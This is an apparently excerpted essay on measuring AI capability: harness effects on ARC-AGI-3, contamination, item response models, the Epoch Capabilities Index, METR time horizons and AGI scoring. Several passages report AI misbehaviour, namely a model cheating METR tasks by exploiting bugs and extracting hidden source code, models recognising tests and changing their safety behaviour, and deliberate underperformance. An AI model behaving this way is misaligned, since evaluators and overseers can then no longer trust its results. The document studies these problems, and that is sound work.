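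Higher spending can't explain this gap, because the adapter runs cost less. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), by contrast, the harnesses that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 also cost more. The extra computation may have improved their scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also keeps working for longer, so better play could partly explain the higher cost.

In July, OpenAI had already offered an explanation for its models' low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits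 from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

Neither score belongs to the model alone, because the model can't press a key without a harness. In the formal theory, Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are two agents, because they have different policies.

The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do. The adapter preserves Astra's earlier reasoning, just as the people who set the human baseline could remember theirs. With the Standard harness, Astra is more like a person who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to rely on notes. OpenAI also says it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so the adapter is closer to ordinary use.

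To compare models, the evaluator needs figures from the same harness. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a shared harness for comparing models, but accepts that each system may use its own when the evaluator compares complete systems. TNW reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Even a shared harness can favour some models, because a harness that discards reasoning does the most harm to models that depend on it.

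ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it run its own code. Astra wrote programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats this result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no way to run code. This distinction makes sense when comparing the model with people, but an employer who would always let the model run code has no reason to exclude the result.

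### When a score overstates ability

A child who has seen the answers can get full marks on a matrix test without finding a single pattern. Language models may have read the answers during training, or may find them online during the test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed ChatGPT models to about 4.7 million test samples in a year (Balloccu et al., 2024). The GAIA questions Starace used also have public answers. He had planned to repeat the test on questions with secret answers but didn't, so we don't know how much memorisation contributed to his scores.

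Even a little memorisation can inflate an agent's score. If an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right but had memorised 30 of those answers, it solved only 50 of the other 70, or about 71%. An evaluator usually doesn't know which answers an agent has memorised, but can write new questions of the same kind and check whether the score drops.

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the way the test works. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On METR's usual harness, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested.

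METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
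| Count as success | over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This prevents the model from earning credit by cheating, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes assumes that the model could have solved all of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

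METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. The best remedy would be to fix the bugs and run the same tasks again. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may help. The score should reflect the skill the task was meant to measure, even though finding a bug in a test also takes skill.

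### Agents that recognise a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, and a language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Li and colleagues tested this by giving 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

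These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked to. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which gives a lower limit. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but they may still have noticed.

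Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour, but at least some models seem to act on that recognition. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

When a model recognises a test, this is a bigger problem for evaluators who want to know how the model will behave than for those who want to know what it can do. A model that proves a theorem has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But if it refuses to help with a crime, it may have refused only because it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

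The main risk in a test of ability is that the agent does badly on purpose. A child may do this to avoid harder lessons, and a 2025 study by van der Weij and colleagues found that language models can do it too. An evaluator can look for scores below chance, failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones, or much better work in ordinary use than on the test. None of these signs proves intent, since an agent may fail an easy task because of the interface, for example. An agent that underperforms carefully may also show none of them.

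Asking the agent doesn't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues note that their method relies on the untested assumption that models answer honestly when asked whether a transcript looks like a test. An evaluator can also vary the wording, the incentives and the setting. If the agent fails in the same way each time, deliberate underperformance becomes less likely and inability more likely, though never certain.

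### How to report the attempt

To judge an agent's failure, a reader needs to know what the evaluator tried, but researchers often leave this out. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details.

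*InferenceBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on making language models run faster, is a good example. It publishes its scripts. It also gives the exact version of each harness, because developers can make undocumented changes to their harnesses. If an agent stops early, the test resumes it until the time runs out, so that giving up doesn't count as inability.

AISI recommends starting from a baseline, running a small pilot and reporting techniques that failed as well as those that worked. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing the score at a range of budgets and comparing models only at the same budget. An evaluator who followed this advice for an imaginary model might write:

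> We tested version 2.1 of the model on 3 September 2026, with reasoning set to high and a budget of 10 million tokens per problem. It solved 31 of 100 problems at the first attempt and 44 within five attempts. A program checked every answer. We chose the best of four prompts on 20 separate practice problems. With a second harness, which let it write a plan first, the model solved only 27 at the first attempt. We counted three cases of cheating as failures, and counting them as successes would raise the first-attempt score from 31 to 34. The score was still rising when the budget ran out, so the model can probably solve more of these problems than we observed.

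## Putting results on a scale

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 25% on FrontierMath. But when both models took the same test, a mock version of an American school competition, GPT-4 got 1% and GPT-5 got 87%. All four scores come from *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results.

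A percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the agent. It also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but almost nothing on FrontierMath. Even on a single test, equal gains may not be equally impressive. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% has eliminated a fifth of its mistakes, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has eliminated ten elevenths of them.

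### The item response model

Psychologists have a similar problem when students take different versions of an exam. They often use an item response model, which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a test-taker gets an item right, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability.

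Suppose θ is 1.5, b is 1 and a is 2. Then a(θ − b) is 1, and P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Raising θ to 2.5 raises P to 95%, and raising it to 3.5 raises P to 99%. The first extra unit of ability adds 22 percentage points and the next adds only 4, although the two steps are equal on the model's ability scale.

The steps look equal in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 73% chance gives odds of about 2.7. The natural logarithm of the odds equals a(θ − b), which is 1 in this case. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

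Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded results. These values can put test-takers on the same scale even if they never answered the same questions. Suppose each of three models takes an easy test, a hard test or both, and a is 1 for both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| L | 50% | Not taken |
| M | 88% | 27% |
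| N | Not taken | 50% |

M's log-odds are 2 on the easy test and −1 on the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. L scored 50% on the easy test and N scored 50% on the hard one, so the ability of each equals the difficulty of the test they took. N is therefore 3 units more able than L. The formula predicts that N would get 95% on the easy test and L would get 5% on the hard one.

This comparison relies entirely on M. If M had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, the gap between L and N would be 2 units instead of 3.

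### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. Epoch AI keeps the result up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item because results for individual questions often aren't available. P is the model's score on the benchmark, b is the benchmark's overall difficulty, and a reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. The more they vary, the smaller a is, because scores rise more slowly as models improve. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index.

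The fitted abilities predict scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Its predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every value of a. Someone therefore has to choose two fixed points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because other fixed points would give a different percentage.

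Differences between scores are more informative. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway between the other two. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists its index score as 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. That gap is about 70% as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Very small differences in ECI mean little. In Epoch's published data, GPT-5 scores 150.00 with medium reasoning and 149.63 with high, yet it did better with high reasoning on both the mock competition and FrontierMath. The index also does not measure speed or price, and a model that is excellent in one field but poor elsewhere may get a low score.

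### Whether the points are equal steps

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any measure of AI capability has such equal steps. A degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a huge gain in capability or almost none. Lewis accepts that the scores can usually rank models, but not that they show how much better one model is than another.

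The mathematics supports him. Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator could replace each ability θ with e^θ, do the same for difficulties, and change the formula to take the logarithms of both first. Every prediction would stay the same, but the abilities would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second gap would be much larger than the first. The equal steps come from the choice of formula, and test data cannot show that they are right.

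This affects claims about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. On the rewritten scale, even a constant 0.35 units a year would look like acceleration. The change in 2024 may well be real, since progress did speed up relative to the earlier trend on the same scale, but the claim that the pace doubled depends on the scale. Their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

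### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
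2. Run the AI model on each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Because human times fix the difficulty in advance, the results of other AI models don't affect it.

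METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. There are about 3.4 doublings between 27 minutes and 289 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 1.39/3.4, or about 0.4, each time task length doubles.

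| Task length for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This slope is gentle, so a small error in the success rate makes a large difference to the horizon. If the model had done 5 percentage points better on tasks near the midpoint, its 50% horizon would have been about 40% longer. With this slope, the 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

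The time an AI model spends working on a task is usually several times shorter than its horizon would suggest. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, and the model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

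The Opus 4.5 figures date from December 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's newest results, published in November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

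### Tests that are too easy

A test can measure an agent's ability only if the agent fails some of it. If the agent solves every item, its ability could be just above the level the hardest item requires or far beyond it. Items that the agent almost always solves add little information. Under the item response model, an item the agent has a 99% chance of solving provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating item it has a 50% chance of solving.

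METR ran into this problem in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The horizon was about twice that of the previous leading model, which was only two months older, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this apparent leap may be a statistical artefact.

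For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Running those tasks more times wouldn't help much, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task.

A wide interval that stretches mainly upwards is a sign of a ceiling. An evaluator who sees this can look at the 80% horizon, which is shorter and so falls where there are more tasks. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's test still had room at that level. On an ordinary benchmark, a ceiling shows up as several models scoring close to 100% while still differing on harder tests.

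Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but calibrating them takes many hours of skilled work. Three people attempting each of 50 tasks at 40 hours per task would need 6,000 hours in total. Cotra notes that the long tasks in METR's set more often have estimated times. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that take 20, the horizon may be twice as long as it should be.

Benchmark designers also have to trade range against precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a designer with 1,000 questions to write. If the questions are all about equally hard, they distinguish well between agents near that level but poorly between others. Spreading out the difficulty covers more agents but leaves fewer questions for each level. A test can also be too hard. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost every model still scored near zero on them.

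### Faulty items

If a test's answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a perfect mathematician who works honestly gets 90%. The item response model assumes that scores can rise to 100%, so it treats those questions as very hard and underestimates the best agents.

Such errors are common even in prominent benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Some problems with errors can still be answered correctly, but scores from before and after the correction come from different tests.

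OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in 2024 after software developers had screened the original benchmark for unfair problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them still had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score about 84%.

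OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. An evaluator can't assume these two faults cancel out, because they affect different models by different amounts.

If the best models all level off at about the same score below 100%, some items may be faulty. An item is also suspect if strong models fail it as often as weak ones, which gives it an estimated discrimination near zero. Extremely hard items can also produce both patterns, so somebody has to check the answers. In a time-horizon study, failures on short tasks are the most suspicious. A broken five-minute task that no agent can pass flattens the fitted curve and tends to shorten the 80% horizon in particular.

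### Units that depend on the sample

A model's ECI score can change even if nobody has retested the model. Epoch fits all abilities and difficulties together, so a new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the scores of older models. Epoch may also change the two fixed points.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores can't be compared with Epoch's. If one model scores 155 on one version and another model scores 150 on the other, we can't tell from the scores which model is better.

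Measurements in hours also depend on the sample, though hours seem less arbitrary than index points. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, noted that the estimated rate of progress had become much faster. The estimates also depend on the programmers METR hires to do the tasks. If they worked twice as fast, every task length and every horizon would halve without any change in the AI models.

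An evaluator can test for this by recalculating the result on another scale or with some items left out. Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to measure how far the models in academic papers trail the best available ones. When they used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead, which covered 55% of the papers, two of their main results kept the same direction. A result can keep its direction on a new scale even if its size in points changes.

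### Whether a test measures what its name claims

A scale can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that researchers often design AI benchmarks without any formal notion of validity, so a higher average score doesn't show why a model succeeds or whether it will do well outside the test.

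The name of a scale often describes a broader ability than its items test. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the ECI into four abilities and finds that models have surpassed every human group on "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning". But it adds that this arguably reflects how much the models can recall more than their ability to do science.

The tasks behind METR's time horizons are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Many readers take an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do any job for a working day, which is broader than METR's name for the measure implies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use. Horizons grew exponentially in those areas too, but their lengths differed greatly from one area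 to another.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that the human sample was small and biased, and that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work. It also likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project.

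Some of METR's own results support the objection. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

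Evaluators often support a new measure by showing that it agrees with an older one. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 3 hours, and GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher, which would make its horizon about ten times as long, or 32 hours. That is fairly close to the horizon of a working week in METR's latest results.

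The agreement shows that the two scales largely measure the same thing, but that thing may be skill at tasks a program can check. Both scores have also risen with almost every generation of models, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a stricter test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, itself a set of software tasks, made predictions of time horizons on software tasks worse than using no scores at all, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. Few models were compared, but the result suggests that a benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to what its scores predict.

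Results from actual work would be better evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares 80% horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is imperfect because employees choose which tasks to give to AI and the work depends on knowledge that METR's tasks don't require. But tests and jobs differ in these ways, so a gap this large is a good reason not to read the horizons as forecasts of what AI can do at work.

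METR raised the same concern in a separate report that month. It warned that Anthropic's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

An evaluator can examine what each question in a benchmark requires instead of trusting the benchmark's name. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, each with levels from 0 to 5, for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used written descriptions of the levels to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

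A question's 18 ratings form its demand profile. A chemistry question might need level 4 in scientific knowledge but only level 2 in reasoning. The researchers also gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated, for each demand, the level at which a model succeeds half the time. These levels form the model's ability profile. A model with level 5 in reasoning and level 2 in scientific knowledge would probably fail the chemistry question, even if its overall score is excellent.

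The profiles showed that a benchmark's name can misdescribe what it tests. One benchmark, based on civil service examinations, was supposed to test logical reasoning but also relied heavily on specialised knowledge. A low score could therefore mean that a model reasons badly or lacks that knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the models' past results to predict success on individual questions. Its predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. They were more accurate than predictions based on the wording of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. How impressive 88% is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model solves 80% of the questions, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

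The ratings don't change when a new model takes the test, which avoids one weakness of the ECI. But they depend on the 18 scales and on how GPT-4o applies them. The 15 models are also old, so the 88% is weak evidence of how well the method predicts current ones. An evaluator could check this by rating new tasks and recording predictions for a current model before running it on them.

### How close these scales come to universal intelligence

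None of these scales estimates Υ, an average reward over all computable environments, weighted by program length. Their units, such as index points or hours of human work, aren't rewards. Test designers also choose tasks that people find useful, interesting or easy to check, regardless of program length.

An item response model could still help with part of the calculation, because it predicts how an agent would do on items it hasn't attempted. Suppose an agent has an ability of 2, and three items have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, each with a discrimination of 1. The agent's predicted chances of success are 88%, 50% and 12%. If the items were the three environments in the earlier example, with weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.03125, the weighted sum of these chances would be about 0.29.

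The evaluator can't extend this sum to the remaining environments, because using the model requires knowing how difficult each one is. The evaluator has to estimate that difficulty from results on the environment itself or on similar items, since program length measures complexity, not difficulty.

In the item response model, if every item has a positive discrimination, an agent with a higher θ has a better chance on every item, so it ranks higher under any weighting. This assumption would remove much of the problem of choosing weights, but agents A and B don't fit it, because A does better in the first environment and B does better in the other two.

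Real models don't fit it perfectly either. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. When two models have similar overall ability but different strengths, their order on the index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

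## Deciding whether one number is justified

Tests in several areas give an agent a profile of scores, while the formula for universal intelligence gives it one number. An evaluator can average the profile, use a mean that penalises weak areas, look for a common factor behind the scores, or publish the profile as it is.

Suppose two new agents are tested on reasoning, knowledge, vision and memory. One scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 (profile A), and the other scores 0.65 on all four (profile B).

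| Way of combining | Profile A | Profile B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.65 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.65 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.65 | B |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, and the harmonic mean divides 4 by the sum of 1/score.

The right choice depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needs only one of the four, and all four are needed equally often, the agent with profile A succeeds 70% of the time and the agent with profile B 65%. If every task needs all four, and one failure ruins the result, the chances multiply, so A succeeds 7% of the time and B 18%. The geometric mean always ranks agents in the same order as this product.

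Universal intelligence is a weighted arithmetic mean over environments, not abilities. An environment that needs all four abilities gives a low reward to an agent that lacks one, so the formula doesn't need an extra penalty for the missing ability. A test that measures each ability separately doesn't capture this effect, so the evaluator has to account for it when choosing a mean to combine the scores.

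The ranking also depends on how the tests are divided into areas. If the reasoning, knowledge and vision tests measure much the same thing, the evaluator might merge them into one area. A's arithmetic mean then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and B ranks first by every method in the table.

### Scoring AI models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean of scores on ten abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

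| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the totals say nothing about current systems.

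Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison conflicts with their use of an average, which lets strong parts make up for weak ones. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not whether it qualifies. Scores stop at 100%, so any of the means reaches 100% only if every ability does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile.

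Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, revises the score to penalise uneven profiles. He uses a family of means:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The s's are the n scores, and the exponent p determines how far a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. For the two profiles above, A scores higher when p is above about 0.65, and B scores higher below that. Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by averaging M over all values from −1 to 1, which gives A about 0.51 and B 0.65.

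| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.

GPT-5 has a zero for storing memories, which would make its geometric mean 0. It gets 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. With a thousandth instead, it would get about 31%, and with a trillionth about 4%. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement to use. The average over p is less sensitive to the replacement, but a single zero still lowers it a lot. A model with nine perfect scores and one zero would get about 38%, compared with 90% on the arithmetic mean.

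GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to 58%.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning comes from five subtests, including a zero for working out unstated rules from feedback. The geometric mean of the subtests is 5%, or 19% if they carry their original weights. Dividing an ability into more subtests makes a zero more likely, so evaluators who use a measure that penalizes zeros need a good reason for where they divide it. Fourati concludes that no single number, including his own, fully captures general intelligence.

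How much a weakness should count also depends on whether the agent can work around it. Language models use long inputs in place of long-term memory and search engines in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds brittle and say that long inputs fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But long inputs may be enough for a task that takes an hour, and a severe penalty for lacking long-term memory would then be misleading.

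### The general factor in people

Psychologists have better grounds than most for measuring a person's intelligence with one number. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, g, affects performance on all of them.

To see how strong this tendency is, researchers calculate the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, this sum accounts for a share of the variance equal to

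(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The first factor explains 10% of the variance in ten unrelated tests, and 46% in ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40–60% for human tests. The human factor, g, is also stable, since estimates from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and useful, since it predicts education, job performance and health.

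These results justify a summary score for people, but they don't prove that a single ability causes the correlations. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on a random 40 of them. Two tests then share 16 processes on average, and their scores correlate at about 16/40, or 0.4. With ten such tests, one summary score would capture about 46% of the variance, well within the range found in people, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability. The correlations may also arise because abilities help each other develop, as when reading adds to knowledge and knowledge makes reading easier.

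Whatever its cause, a factor describes the differences within one population. Across 50 chess programs that can't translate and 50 translation programs that can't play chess, the two skills would correlate at −1, even if they correlate positively among the people who wrote the programs. Researchers who find a factor in people therefore have to test for it again in machines.

Finding one there still wouldn't put people and machines on the same scale. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI human tests, explains that comparing populations requires measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same ability are equally likely to do well on the test, whatever their population.

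*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports signs that this condition fails. The study adapted three psychological tests for ten language models. People solve about 81% of one set of matrix puzzles shown as pictures, but only about 44% of a set written in symbols, while the models did better with text. In a game that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the only models that had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people. The comparison used only about ten people per test and models from 2025, but it shows how a person and a model can get the same total for different reasons.

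### The factor among language models

Several studies have treated models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early one by Ilić and Gignac (2024). The other two studies in the table are from 2026.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
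| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

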